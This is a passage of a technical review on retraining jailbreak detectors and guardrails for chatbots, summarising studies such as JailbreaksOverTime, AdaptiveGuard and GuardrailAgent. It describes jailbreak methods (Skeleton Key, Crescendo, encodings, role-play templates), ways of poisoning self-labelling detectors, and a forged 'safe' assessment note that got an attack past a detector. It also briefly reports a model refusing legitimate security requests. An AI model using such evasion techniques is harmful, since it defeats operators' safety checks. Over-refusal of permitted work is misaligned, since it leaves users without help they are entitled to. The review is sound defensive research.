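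The company can learn more from the same amount of reviewing by sampling unevenly. It might review one in 100 prompts that score just below the threshold and one in 10,000 of the rest. It can still estimate how many attacks it is missing, because it knows each prompt's chance of selection and can weight the results to match. A reviewed prompt that had a one in 100 chance of selection counts as 100 prompts.

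*Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance* (2020) adjusts how often the learner checks its predictions to the number of mistakes found so far. The learner checks an item it has predicted to be negative with probability √((*m* + 1)/*t*), where *m* is the number of mistakes and *t* the number of items checked. After 10,000 checks, the probability is 2% with three mistakes and 10% with 99. Jiang and colleagues cite a study of spam filtering in which random checking did worse than learning from whatever labels were available. Their method adds a margin for uncertainty to each score, so that the inputs with the most uncertain scores are more likely to get a label.

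Sangfor also looks for unfamiliar conversations by measuring how far each one is from the ten most similar training examples. It keeps those whose distance is above the 99th percentile for the training data, then groups similar ones. When a group reaches 30 members, the security team decides whether it is a new kind of harm, a harmless change in what customers ask about, or noise. This method would miss an attack that closely resembles the harmless training data.

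### Self-labelling in JailbreaksOverTime

Piet and colleagues tested whether a detector could do without reviewers after its first month. Their dataset contains 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023. The harmless prompts are real ones from WildChat. About 900 of the jailbreaks come from forums and prompt-sharing sites, and the researchers confirmed them by hand.

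The other 3,000 are partly simulated. The researchers took 76 jailbreak templates from JailbreakChat, a website where users voted on which ones worked, and drew ten jailbreaks for each day. On average, half of the draws represented novices, who pick a template in proportion to its total votes. The rest represented experienced users, who pick in proportion to the votes it is currently gaining. For example, if three templates have 60, 30 and 10 votes, and gained 1, 1 and 8 of them today, the third attracts 10% of novices and 80% of experienced users, so it makes up about 45% of the day's jailbreaks. The researchers then gave each jailbreak its own harmful question.

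Each week, the self-trained detector labelled every new prompt, and the researchers trained the next version on those labels and all the earlier data. They compared it with a detector that never changed after the first month and with one retrained weekly on correct human labels for every prompt. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the fixed detector caught 95.8% of jailbreaks, and both retrained detectors caught 99.7%.

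Self-labelling works if attacks change in small steps. Suppose a new jailbreak reuses enough old wording for the detector to score it 0.9. The detector labels it an attack, and the next version learns the new wording and can then recognise a further variation. If the new jailbreak scores only 0.3, the detector labels it harmless and the next version learns to let it through. Changes in this dataset tend to be small because its 3,000 draws come from only 76 templates, so each template appears about 40 times on average.

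The results were worse when the researchers gave the detector less data to start with or used a smaller model. The table gives true positive rates at a false positive rate of 1%.

| Initial labels, retraining schedule and model | Never retrained | Human labels | Self-made labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month, weekly | 98.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| One week, weekly | 98.0% | 99.8% | 97.5% |
| One week, monthly | 98.0% | 99.8% | 96.7% |
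| One week, every two months | 98.0% | 99.7% | 96.3% |
| One month, weekly, smaller model (TinyLlama) | 93.5% | 99.7% | 94.6% |
| One month, weekly, training only a final layer | 96.4% | 99.9% | 95.6% |

With only one week of initial labels, self-labelling did slightly worse than never retraining. At a stricter false positive rate of 0.3%, self-labelling still helped, with 97.3% against 95.5%, but the self-trained detector could not reach a false positive rate of 0.1%. The retraining schedule mattered less when the detector started with a full month of labels. Monthly retraining then did as well as weekly retraining on the last month of data.

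Piet and colleagues also tried to save computing time by training only on the half of the new prompts that the detector was least sure about. The true positive rate at 1% false positives fell from 99.8% to 97.8%, just below the fixed detector. Self-made labels are probably least reliable on these prompts, but wrong labels are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Ming and colleagues saw a similar drop with checked labels. When they trained only on gambling requests that the old guardrail found hard, the F1 score was 90.1, compared with 97.3 for the full set and 98.6 when they put some easy examples back.

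A model that trains on its own labels can reinforce its mistakes, which malware researchers call *self-poisoning*. *LFreeDA* (2025) cites evidence that these errors spread rapidly when drift is severe. *ADAPT* (2025) still uses the model's own labels but is more selective about which to trust, and reports consistent improvements on malware. In *MORPH* (2024), some labels from human analysts reduced the damage. *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time* (2026) reports that labelling 10% of new samples, chosen by the detector, worked nearly as well as labelling them all. That would save an anti-malware company a lot of labelling, but a service that receives a million prompts a day would still need 100,000 labels a day.

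The proportion of attacks in the test data also matters. Jailbreaks make up about a sixth of JailbreaksOverTime. At a true positive rate of 99.7% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, about 99.5% of the prompts labelled as attacks would be attacks. If only one prompt in 1,000 were an attack, about half of those labels would be wrong at the same error rates. The researchers found 54 jailbreaks in the WildChat data, or about one prompt in 365. They may have missed some, because they checked only prompts that produced a toxic answer. At that rate, about a quarter of the attack labels would be wrong. The experiment does not show whether self-labelling would still work with so many errors.

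The jailbreaks and harmless prompts also came mostly from different sources, so a detector might separate them partly by the style of each source. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) warns that mixing data from incompatible sources is a common cause of bias.

The most important limit is that Piet and colleagues assume attackers use fixed methods and don't try to evade the detector. They also leave out attacks spread over several messages and jailbreaks that work for only one question. Their result supports self-labelling against jailbreaks that rise and fall in popularity. But an informed attacker who finds a prompt that the detector scores at 0.3 gets a harmful answer and also puts the prompt into the next training set with the label "harmless". Some attackers will do this to corrupt the detector.

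### Labelling an attack by its effect

For attacks that the detector does not recognise, Piet and colleagues developed *active monitoring*, which tests what a prompt does to a model. It has three steps:

1. Check whether the chatbot's answer was harmful, using an automatic moderation tool. If not, stop. This keeps the cost down, since most prompts get harmless answers.
2. Split the prompt into the jailbreak and the harmful question. A language model does this correctly about 95% of the time.
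3. Put ten other harmful questions into the jailbreak, each about a different kind of harm, and give the results to a small language model. If the answers contain at least five different kinds of harm, label the prompt a jailbreak.

The researchers count kinds of harm because some long prompts make the model ignore the new question and answer the original one. If the original question was about violence, ten such answers would count as only one kind of harm, and five are required. The score is also low if the model refuses the new questions.

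On the main dataset, active monitoring caught 95.9% of jailbreaks that had produced a harmful answer, at a false positive rate of 1%. It caught 81.5% of all attempts, including failed ones. The self-trained detector did better on this data but badly on two kinds of automated attack it had never seen: GCG, which adds a string of near-nonsense to a harmful request, and AutoDAN.

| Share of successful attacks caught | Active monitoring | Self-trained detector |
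|---|---|---|
| GCG | 79% | 14% |
| AutoDAN | 51% | 10% |

When active monitoring missed an attack, it was usually because the language model failed to separate the jailbreak from the question in a prompt that was partly nonsense. Some false alarms occurred because the small model answered harmful questions even without a jailbreak, and others because the moderation tool reacted to words such as "wound" in harmless text.

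Piet and colleagues suggest using active monitoring to flag new attacks for an analyst, because its false positive rate may be too high for automatic retraining. On the main dataset, it could find about 43% of the jailbreaks that the self-trained detector missed. Most of the others had not produced a harmful answer, so the process stopped at the first step. Missing some of these may be acceptable, since a jailbreak that never works does little damage.

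### Where else labels can come from

Labels are most useful for finding a detector's blind spots when they come from a person or system that does not share those blind spots. Such labels usually cost more or arrive later.

| Source | Cost and delay | Independence from the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts | High for every input, within hours or days | Good judgement, but often only on inputs the detector flagged |
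| Self-labelling | Almost nothing, immediate | None |
| Observed effects | Low to moderate, from minutes to months | Good if the effect is visible whether or not the detector flagged the input |
| User reports | Low, with an unpredictable delay | Good, but only for harm that somebody notices and reports |
| Bug bounties | High for each finding, with an unpredictable delay | High, since finding what the detector misses is the aim |

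How long it takes to observe the effects depends on the harm. Cardholders may take weeks to notice a fraudulent payment and dispute it. According to a talk published by InfoQ, Stripe excludes the most recent 60 days from its training data because many fraudulent payments in that period still look legitimate. Active monitoring can produce a label as soon as the chatbot has answered, but it cannot show whether anyone used the answer to do harm.

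User reports work best when the user is the victim, because a person who has just jailbroken a chatbot has no reason to report it. Sangfor hears about problems because its customers are businesses that run chatbots for other people, such as a bank that noticed the guardrail letting gambling requests through.

A study of police patrols suggests that reports alone won't remove selection bias. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models a system that sends officers where past data show the most crime. The officers find more crime there, so the system sends them back, whatever the true crime rates are. Including crimes reported by residents weakens this loop but does not entirely remove it. A company that adds a few user reports to a large set of flagged prompts could have the same problem.

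Bug bounties and hired testers supply attacks that are new to every monitor, but the number they find depends on how much effort they put in. To compare several versions of a language-model detector, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) therefore counts serious vulnerabilities per thousand tester queries. It measures false alarms on harmless prompts by the refusal rate on production traffic in the first week after release, which covers requests that testers might never think to make.

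Companies can also combine a cheap source of labels with an expensive one. *Reviewer Integration and Performance Measurement for Malware Detection* (2015) uses verdicts from commercial antivirus programs, which miss malware more often than they flag harmless files, so human reviewers check files that no antivirus program has detected. The detector automatically relabels those with very high scores as malware, and the reviewers take the ones that score just below. This uses a limited budget well, but malware that the detector gives a low score gets no review.

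### Choosing an update when analysts are scarce

In *Adapting Under Fire*, Rivas, Saika and colleagues (2025) built a system that automatically decides when to ask for labels for a network intrusion detector, a model that classifies packets of network data as malicious or harmless. In *Contrastive Adversarial Agents for Intentional Drift Induction in Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, an AAAI symposium paper, Rivas and Piplai (2026) tested the approach against a more varied group of attackers.

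In both studies, a second program reads the detector's accuracy and its false positive and false negative rates. It also reads three measures of how far the traffic has moved: the change in the average of each feature, the Kullback-Leibler divergence and the *Wasserstein distance*. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average amount by which values in one distribution have to move to match another. For example, if every packet grew by 10 bytes, the distance for packet size would be 10. The program then chooses among four ways of updating the detector:

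- Active learning asks analysts to label the packets that the detector is least sure about, up to a fixed budget.
- Online learning updates the detector on a random selection from the newest batch.
- Continual learning combines typical packets, which the detector finds easy, with ones it finds hard, so that it learns new patterns without losing old ones.
- Pseudo-labelling, the researchers' term for self-labelling, trains on the detector's confident verdicts and needs no analysts.

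The program learns by trial and error, earning a reward of 10 points if an update raises accuracy above a target. Otherwise the reward is −10*r* + 50(change in accuracy), where *r* is the fraction of the available training data used. An update that uses 5% of the data and raises accuracy from 70% to 76% earns −0.5 + 3 = 2.5 points. One that uses 40% and lowers accuracy by one percentage point earns −4 − 0.5 = −4.5 points.

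In the 2025 study, the average reward was 0.22 points for active learning, 0.15 for online learning, −1.47 for continual learning and −4.66 for pseudo-labelling, in which the detector labels its own data. The program gradually stopped relying on pseudo-labelling. The reward penalises the amount of data used but not the analysts' time. Pseudo-labelling can take every packet the detector is confident about, while active and online learning have fixed budgets, so some of its low score may come from using more data.

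Rivas and colleagues recommend that organisations short of time label a small random sample of packets, and found that as few as 20 could help. Active learning sometimes stalled because it selects packets the detector is uncertain about, and there were too few of them. It can also miss a new attack that the detector confidently misclassifies, whereas a random sample may include that attack for an analyst to label.

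The measures of traffic helped the program choose an update. With all the information, the program raised the detector's accuracy on a new dataset from 62–65% to 87–92%, depending on how the researchers trained the program. Without the traffic measures, it reached only 72–85%. Without the accuracy and error rates, but with the traffic measures, it reached 86–87%. This is encouraging because an operator can measure changes in traffic without labels.

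The four attackers in the 2026 study were programs trained to alter packets in different ways. In one test, the second attacker cut the detector's accuracy from 96% to 35%, and retraining brought it back to 92%. The labels collected after that attack had not prepared the detector for the third attacker, which cut its accuracy to 7% before retraining brought it back to 88%.

In these experiments, even choosing the update required labels, because the reward depends on accuracy on a test set. The researchers could calculate the reward because their datasets were already fully labelled. On live traffic, an operator would have to pay analysts to label a fresh test set before the program could learn when to call on them.

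## Retraining a separate detector

Once an operator has correctly labelled attacks to train on, the retraining loop depends on premise 3, that training on observed attacks also stops their variants. A variant may be the same trick with a new harmful question, as when most people copy a jailbreak from a forum. It may also be a trick that someone changed because the old version stopped working.

### Learning from one example of each attack

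Peng and colleagues built the first benchmark for this idea in 2024. They put each of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B) behind Llama Guard 2, an eight-billion-parameter detector that checks every prompt. They attacked these systems with six strategies. The defender saw examples of each strategy and was then tested on new examples and on an altered version of the strategy.

| Strategy | How it works | Altered version |
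|---|---|---|
| PAIR | Another language model rewrites a prompt until the chatbot gives in | Adds translated words, misspellings and random characters |
| ReNeLLM | Hides the request in a table or Python script for the chatbot to complete | Hides it in an unfinished paragraph |
| Skeleton Key | Tells the chatbot to add a warning to harmful answers instead of refusing | Also tells it to begin by agreeing |
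| Many-shot | Fills the prompt with examples of harmful answers | Uses more examples |
| Crescendo | Moves towards the forbidden subject over several messages | Writes the messages in leetspeak (digits for letters) or base64 (a standard text encoding) |
| Cipher | Encodes the request in a Caesar cipher or as ASCII codes | Uses Morse code |

In the hardest setting, the defender saw only one successful prompt per strategy. That is too little to train on, so the researchers used proliferation, in which a language model writes variants of the prompt. The model first summarised how the observed prompt worked, then made 1,000 attempts at writing variants for each strategy.

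Many of these attempts failed. One Skeleton Key variant was meant to be a request for instructions to make a bomb from household items, but became a request for a device to warn a community of an emergency. Unless someone removes prompts like this, the detector learns to classify harmless questions as attacks.

Peng and colleagues retrained the detector on 5,000 to 6,000 jailbreaks and as many harmless prompts from WildChat. They used *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small correction to them. If *W* is one of the model's weight matrices, the retrained model uses

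*W′ = W + (α/r) BA*

Here *A* and *B* are thin matrices, *r* is their shorter dimension, and *α* scales the correction. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, full retraining would adjust 16.8 million numbers. With *r* = 8, the value in this experiment, *A* and *B* together contain 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% of that total. After training, the researchers reset the detector's threshold to keep the refusal rate unchanged, so that the detector could not improve just by blocking more of everything.

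The update cut the average attack success rate more than 240-fold on the original strategies and more than 15-fold on the altered ones. For example, a 30% success rate would fall to about 0.1% on the original strategies and about 2% on the altered ones.

The benchmark also compared this method with four others:

| Method | What the update does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Guard fine-tuning | Retrains the detector's weights | Best on original and altered attacks, with little increase in refusals |
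| Regex | Adds text patterns that block any matching prompt | More than a 15-fold cut on original attacks, but much less effective on altered ones |
| Embedding | Trains a simple classifier on numerical summaries of prompts | Also lost much of its effect on altered attacks |
| Guard few-shot | Shows the detector the five most similar known attacks alongside each prompt | Held up better on altered attacks than regex or embedding |
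| Defense prompt | Adds a reminder of the chatbot's principles to the user's message | Sometimes did better on altered attacks than on original ones |

A text pattern that blocks "developer mode" stops everyone who pastes in that forum prompt, but it misses attackers who change the phrase to "engineer mode".

Fine-tuning worked much better with generated variants. Without them, the attack success rate averaged 12% across original and altered attacks. With 1,000 attempts to generate variants of each strategy, it fell to about 1.3%. The amount of training data does not explain the difference, because the researchers repeated the observed prompts in the runs without variants to make the datasets the same size. Using a stronger language model to write the variants also helped, though less consistently. Even at a 1.3% success rate, a hundred independent attacks would have about a 73% chance of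 at least one success.

Refusals may increase more on other prompts than they did in this test. The harmless training prompts and the refusal test both came from WildChat, and Peng and colleagues think fine-tuning partly fitted the detector to that dataset. A company whose users start asking about something new could see more false alarms.

They also did not study attackers who know how the defence updates, and they warn that such attackers might design new attacks around it. The change needed to get past the detector can be small. Their many-shot attack never got past it in its usual form, but worked once they added a note to each message saying that the message was safe and that its safety assessment should be "safe".

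### Updating whenever a prompt looks unusual

Peng and colleagues gave the defender prompts already known to be attacks. AdaptiveGuard, which Yang and colleagues developed with the toll-road company Transurban in 2025, must instead determine automatically when to update. In a preliminary test, Yang and colleagues found that a version of Llama Guard blocked 72% of harmful requests in plain English but only 12% of the same requests encoded in base64.

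AdaptiveGuard is a detector built on GPT-2, with 137 million parameters. It computes the Mahalanobis distance from each prompt to the average safe prompt and to the average unsafe one, and takes the smaller of the two. If that distance exceeds the 99th percentile for its original training data, the detector updates itself on the prompt using LoRA.

Yang and colleagues tested it on ten kinds of jailbreak. They fed it about 50 prompts of each kind, one at a time, and measured detection on another 50. It reached its best detection rate after a median of two updates, compared with four for Llama Guard. An update took 0.6 seconds. It needed only two updates for templates such as AIM, which tells the chatbot to play an unrestricted character, but took longer for requests in base64 or Zulu.

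All the prompts used for these updates were jailbreaks, so the detector could have scored well by learning that anything unusual is harmful. The test of ordinary prompts could not reveal this problem because it contained only natural-language requests, with no harmless error logs or base64 text. Yang and colleagues also do not describe any step in which a person or another model checks an unusual prompt before the detector trains on it.

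They did compare LoRA with retraining all the weights. Both versions detected nearly all the new jailbreaks, but on ordinary prompts the LoRA version had a median F1 score of 85% and the fully retrained version 80%. The lower score may be worse than it looks. Of the 954 ordinary prompts in the test, 640 were unsafe. If F1 counts unsafe prompts as the positive class, as is usual, a detector that called every prompt unsafe would score

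*F1 = 2 × 640 / (2 × 640 + 314) = 80.3%*

The fully retrained detectors all scored between 80.0% and 80.1%. They may have learned to block almost everything because they were trained only on attacks. The LoRA version seems to have avoided this, since its score stayed within 0.4 percentage points of the original. Peng and colleagues guarded against the problem by including harmless prompts and resetting the threshold.

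### Updating after people confirm a new threat

Ming and colleagues found that AdaptiveGuard's trigger misses harmful content that resembles ordinary traffic. On the four new threats where the trigger fired, it marked only 20% to 60% of the prompts as unusual. Even when the researchers gave AdaptiveGuard the complete training batches for those four, it scored below Sangfor's guardrail, though it scored slightly higher on prompts reproduced from DeepInception, a published role-play attack.

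After Sangfor's security team confirms a threat and the system generates examples of it, the system tests the current detector on each example eight times. It labels an example hard if the detector makes at least one mistake or its average confidence is 0.8 or lower.

The system keeps all the hard examples and some of the easy ones. It keeps up to half as many easy examples as hard ones for the label that the detector handles better, and up to a quarter as many for the other label. Suppose the detector misses many gambling requests, so that 1,200 harmful examples and 400 harmless ones are hard. The system keeps 1,200 + 300 = 1,500 harmful examples and 400 + 200 = 600 harmless ones.

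The extra easy examples correct for a detector that errs mostly in one direction. Sangfor's original guardrail caught only 42.6% of gambling requests but blocked most harmless role-play. When Ming and colleagues reversed the two proportions in the gambling round, the false positive rate rose from 1.5% to 8.0%.

The system then trains a new detector from the base model on everything it has kept from all rounds. The detector can be released if it has an F1 score of at least 95 on the new threat and has lost no more than 5 points on any earlier threat. If it scores below 90 on the new threat, the system generates new data. If it scores between 90 and 95, or has lost more than 5 points on an earlier threat, the system adds a stage of reinforcement learning that penalises missed attacks more heavily than false alarms. Two of the six published rounds needed this stage, which raised the score from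 92.7 to 96.7 in the round on jailbreaks in classical Chinese.

A round took 16 to 24 hours. From April to June 2026, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats. The exception was an attack in a language with little available training data. The system failed on it twice because the language models that generate its examples are weak in such languages.

The six published rounds show how far training on one threat improves detection of another. The table gives F1 scores on test sets that Sangfor drew mainly from real traffic.

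| Threat, in order of training | Original detector | Just before its own round | After its own round | After the sixth round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese | 72.7 | 72.7 | 96.7 | 96.2 |
| Territorial misinformation | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
| Physical-harm misinformation | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| Gambling | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 | 98.2 |
| Role-play | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 | 97.9 |
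| Mathematical symbols | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 | 97.0 |

Five rounds of training on other threats raised the detector's score on requests disguised as mathematical symbols by only about 11 points, and that threat's own round added another 28. The training carried over much better to other attacks that used the same technique. Ming and colleagues tested the final detector on prompts reproduced from published attacks that use the same three disguises. It scored between 92.4 and 97.1 on these sets, although Sangfor had not trained it on them.

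Premise 3 therefore looks much stronger for new examples of a known technique than for new techniques. This is consistent with JailbreaksOverTime, where a detector kept up with jailbreaks that changed in small steps.

### Remembering attacks instead of retraining

*GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) updates a detector without changing any weights. The system uses a general-purpose language model, GPT-4.1-mini, to compare each prompt with about 2,400 stored jailbreaks and with summaries of 30 papers on attack methods. If the prompt passes, the system compares the chatbot's answer with about 900 stored answers from successful jailbreaks. If it flags the answer, the prompt becomes a candidate for the jailbreak store. The system also searches for new papers and public collections of jailbreaks.

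Chang and colleagues chose three chatbots with weak safety training so that the results would mainly reflect the detector. On attacks against one of them, ChatGLM3-6B, GuardrailAgent's prompt check caught 93.1% and its two checks together caught 93.9%, while Llama Guard 4 caught 72.0%. GuardrailAgent wrongly flagged 1.6% of 1,000 harmless prompts, compared with 0.1% for Llama Guard 4. The store already contained prompts from GCG and PAIR, two of the attack families in the test, so GuardrailAgent's detection rates do not measure performance on entirely new attack methods.

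In a separate experiment by Chang and colleagues, the prompt check started with no outside knowledge and learned only from the answer check's feedback. Its detection rate on a mixture of attacks rose from 3.3% to 80.0% after about 90 attack prompts. It learned to detect template attacks almost perfectly from a few examples. It did much worse on PAIR and TAP, which use a language model to rewrite each prompt, so a new prompt may not resemble any stored one.

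The answer check also limits how much the system can learn. Among jailbreaks that got harmful answers from ChatGLM3-6B, the prompt check missed 13.7%, and the answer check caught only 15.9% of those. Out of 1,000 such jailbreaks, about 137 would pass the prompt check. About 22 of these would become candidates for the store, and the system would learn nothing from the other 115.

Bad entries in the store cause false alarms. In one case, a harmless request for a one-day itinerary in Rome matched a stored travel-itinerary prompt that had come from a public collection of jailbreaks. An operator who noticed this could delete the entry, whereas undoing the effect of a wrong label on a retrained detector usually means training it again or going back to an older version.

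Chang and colleagues also tested an attacker who tries to avoid matching the stored prompts. They replaced words in 1,440 jailbreaks with synonyms, for up to 20 rounds, until a prompt was too different to match. 16.1% of the prompts avoided a match this way, but only 3.3% also got past the comparison with attack methods, and 1.4% jailbroke the chatbot. Without rewording, 6.9% had passed the prompt check and 4.9% had jailbroken the chatbot.

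Rewording seems to have weakened the jailbreaks as well as disguising them. But the attacker stopped as soon as a prompt evaded the store, and did not optimise against the rest of the system. An attacker who did so would probably have more success.

### Choosing between weights, rules and memory

The main differences between the three kinds of update are these:

| | Weights | Rules | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
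| Adding an attack | Takes seconds for one LoRA update, or about a day for a full round at Sangfor | Someone, or a language model, writes and tests a pattern | The operator stores an example or a summary |
| Variants | Best results in Peng and colleagues' benchmark | Poor when the wording changes | Good for reused templates, weaker for rewritten prompts |
| Older attacks | The detector may forget them | The rule stays until someone removes it | The entry stays until someone removes it |
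| Correcting a mistake | Retrain or restore an old version | Delete the rule | Delete the entry |

Memory can also make each check slower. GuardrailAgent took 6.8 seconds on average to check a prompt, while AdaptiveGuard took 0.01 seconds. GuardrailAgent spent most of that time waiting for an outside language model to analyse the prompt, so a simpler memory without that step could be much faster. Each GuardrailAgent check also cost about $0.006, which would be $6,000 a day for a million daily prompts.

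An operator can also combine these methods, using a stored example or a narrow rule to block exact copies of a new jailbreak while testing a retrained detector.

### Forgetting older attacks

Catastrophic forgetting happens because a detector uses the same weights for everything it has learned, and training adjusts them to reduce errors on the current examples. If those examples contain only Morse code, nothing prevents training from making the detector better at recognising Morse code but worse at recognising role-play.

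*Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026), a study of network attacks, traces research on this problem to McCloskey and Cohen in 1989. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* describes two main families of remedies. One penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier attacks. In its best-known form, elastic weight consolidation, training minimises

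*L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²*

*L_new* is the error on the new examples, *θᵢ* is a weight, and *θᵢ** is its value before the update. *Fᵢ* estimates how much the weight mattered for the old data, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. Moving a weight of importance 10 by 0.1 adds the same penalty as moving one of importance 0.1 by 1. The detector cannot learn the new attack if *λ* is too high, and it forgets the old ones if *λ* is too low.

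The other family is *replay*, which mixes earlier examples into later training. A small share can be enough. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) studied a language model that had been trained on repeated solutions to reasoning problems and became fragile under further training. When 6.25% of each later batch came from the model's earlier training texts, its extra loss of performance fell from 13.1 points to 1.1. The later training was fairly gentle, so a detector facing very different attacks might need more replay.

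Companies that do not want to store users' prompts may be able to generate replay data instead. In *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), a small language model learned four tasks with three-digit numbers, one after another. When it also trained on examples it had generated of earlier tasks, it forgot none of those tasks. A detector that only outputs a score cannot write its own examples, but another language model could generate attacks like the ones the detector has already learned.

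An evaluation can easily miss forgetting. Yang and colleagues updated a single copy of AdaptiveGuard on ten kinds of jailbreak in turn, and it detected 100% of each kind when tested right after the update for that kind. They concluded that it had retained what it learned, but to measure forgetting, they would have had to retest the earlier kinds after the last update.

Sangfor's results include such tests. After six rounds, the score on each earlier threat had dropped by no more than 0.6 points since that threat's own round. Retraining from the base model on all the kept data is a thorough form of replay. It also keeps a bad round from affecting later versions if the company discards that round. Training took about six hours per round on eight high-end graphics processors. The dataset grows with each round, but keeping only the useful part of each batch slows this.

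Scores on six general safety benchmarks also stayed fairly steady, but one fell from 77.0 to 73.8 after the gambling round and then recovered to 76.8. An operator who tested only for known jailbreaks would have missed that drop.

### Training on attacks against both models

Retraining on past attacks leaves a detector vulnerable to attacks aimed at its new version, as Carlini and Wagner found with the retrained image classifier they tested. Adversarial training is meant to prevent this by attacking the current version throughout training.

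Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024), in *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*, applied adversarial training to a detector that guards an image classifier. They left the classifier unchanged. Their method, RADAR, assumes an attacker who knows both models completely and wants to fool them with the same image. It solves

*min over φ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ( L_CE(f(x + δ), y) + L_BCE(g_φ(x + δ), adv) ) ]*

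This formula describes a contest between attacker and defender:

- *x* is a clean image and *y* is its correct label. *E* means the average over the training images.
- *δ* is the attacker's change to the image. No colour value may change by more than *ε*, which was 16 on a scale from 0 to 255.
- *f* is the classifier. *L_CE* is its error on the altered image, so a high value means that it gives the correct label a low probability.
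- *g_φ* is the detector and *φ* its weights. *L_BCE* is high when the detector gives the altered image a low probability of being adversarial.
- The attacker chooses *δ* to make the sum as large as possible, and the defender then adjusts *φ* to make it smaller.

The researchers attack a batch of images, mix the results with the clean originals, and train the detector to tell them apart. They then attack the updated detector and repeat the process. Including the clean images keeps the detector from labelling every image adversarial.

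Maximising the sum of the two errors can be difficult because a change that fools the classifier may make the image easier to detect. The sum can also be higher for an attack that fails than for one that succeeds. Suppose the detector flags only images to which it gives a probability above 0.5 of being adversarial. One altered image gets a probability of 0.02 for the correct label and 0.9 for being adversarial. Its errors are −ln 0.02 = 3.91 and −ln 0.9 = 0.11, for a total of 4.02, but the detector catches it. Another image gets 0.3 for both, for a total of only 2.41, yet it fools both models if the classifier gives a wrong label a probability above 0.3.

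Training on the first kind of attack would give the detector images it already catches, so Lapid and colleagues use two search methods that Bryniarski and colleagues published in 2021. *Selective projected gradient descent* works only on a goal that the attack has not yet achieved, so once the classifier is wrong, the search works on fooling the detector. *Orthogonal projected gradient descent* removes from each step the part that lies along the other goal's gradient. If the best step for fooling the detector is (2, 1) and the classifier's gradient points along (1, 0), the search takes the step (0, 1), which helps to fool the detector with little effect on the classifier.

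The researchers trained RADAR with the orthogonal attack, then tested it with both attacks. The table shows results for the orthogonal attack, averaged over six neural networks, with attack success rates measured at a false positive rate of 5%.

| Images | AUROC before | AUROC after | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.13 | 0.98 | 84% | 1% |
| SVHN (photographs of house numbers) | 0.00 | 0.99 | 98% | 0% |
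| ImageNet (everyday photographs, 50 of 1,000 classes) | 0.00 | 0.99 | 98% | 0% |

Before RADAR training, the same detectors had perfect AUROC scores against an ordinary attack that ignored them. An AUROC of 0.00 against the informed attacker means that the detector rated almost every adversarial image as more natural than almost every clean one. RADAR nearly eliminated this weakness, and the results for the selective attack were about the same. Most detectors also worked with a different classifier from the one used in their training.

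These 2024 results come from the researchers' own tests. The detector became less reliable when the attacker made smaller changes than those used in training, and attack success reached 17% in some cases. On ImageNet, the average AUROC against the ordinary attack also fell slightly, from 1.00 to 0.98, and for one network it fell to 0.95.

After RADAR training, the attacker's search usually stopped improving within a few steps. Lapid and colleagues took this as a sign that the detector had become robust. But a search can also stall when the model's gradients stop giving useful directions, even though successful attacks still exist. All their attacks relied on gradients, so the tests do not distinguish between these explanations.

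The method also takes a lot of computation, because every training batch requires a new search for attacks. Lapid and colleagues used only 50 ImageNet classes for this reason. Applying RADAR to jailbreaks would be even harder. In its image experiments, *ε* defines exactly which changes the attacker may make, but someone attacking a chatbot can rewrite the whole prompt, switch languages or spread the request over several messages.

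## Retraining the deployed model itself

An attack that gets past an improved detector still works as well on the deployed model as it did before. A company can also retrain the model, changing its weights so that the attack fails even when nothing blocks it.

In the earlier chatbot example, the detector stopped 95% of attempts and 60% of the rest worked, for an attack success rate of 3%. A detector that stops 97.5% would halve that rate. Retraining the chatbot until only 30% of the undetected attempts work would also halve it. Doing both would bring the rate down to 0.75%, as long as the prompts that fool the detector aren't also the ones that work best on the chatbot.

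### One set of weights for everything

Retraining a deployed model differs from retraining a detector mainly because the deployed model uses the same weights to resist attacks and to perform users' tasks.

| | Retraining the detector | Retraining the deployed model |
|---|---|---|
| When someone uses the system | A second program checks the input or the output | The model needs no separate check to resist the attack |
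| Cost and frequency | Low enough for weekly or even immediate updates | High for a large language model, so updates come less often |
| Ordinary answers | Unchanged unless the detector blocks them | Can get worse |
| Too many refusals | The operator can raise the threshold | The company usually has to train the model again |
| Undoing a bad update | Restore the old detector | Restore the old model, and lose whatever else had improved |

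In its simplest form, the training minimises a weighted sum of two errors:

*L(θ) = E[ℓ(f_θ(x), y)] + λ E[ℓ(f_θ(x′), y)]*

Here *f_θ* is the deployed model with weights *θ*, *x* is an ordinary input, *x′* is an attack, and *y* is the correct answer for both inputs. The function *ℓ* measures the error, and *λ* sets how much the attacks count. RADAR instead adjusts only the detector's weights.

Suppose one version of the model has an average error of 0.1 on ordinary inputs and 2.0 on attacks, and another has 0.3 and 0.5. With *λ* at 0.1, the totals are 0.30 and 0.35, so training selects the version that is weak against attacks. With *λ* at 0.5, the totals are 1.10 and 0.55, so training selects the robust version, even though its error on ordinary inputs is three times as high. Sometimes a third version does well on both, but such a version may not exist, and training may not find it if it does.

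For a chatbot, the damage may be that it refuses harmless requests. OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the inappropriate cybersecurity requests in one test, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Fortune (2026) reported that the newer model might also refuse legitimate requests, such as those from people trying to find and patch a vulnerability in their own software. These are two different models, so the comparison doesn't show how much a single round of retraining would increase refusals.

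### Learning a hidden trigger from live inputs

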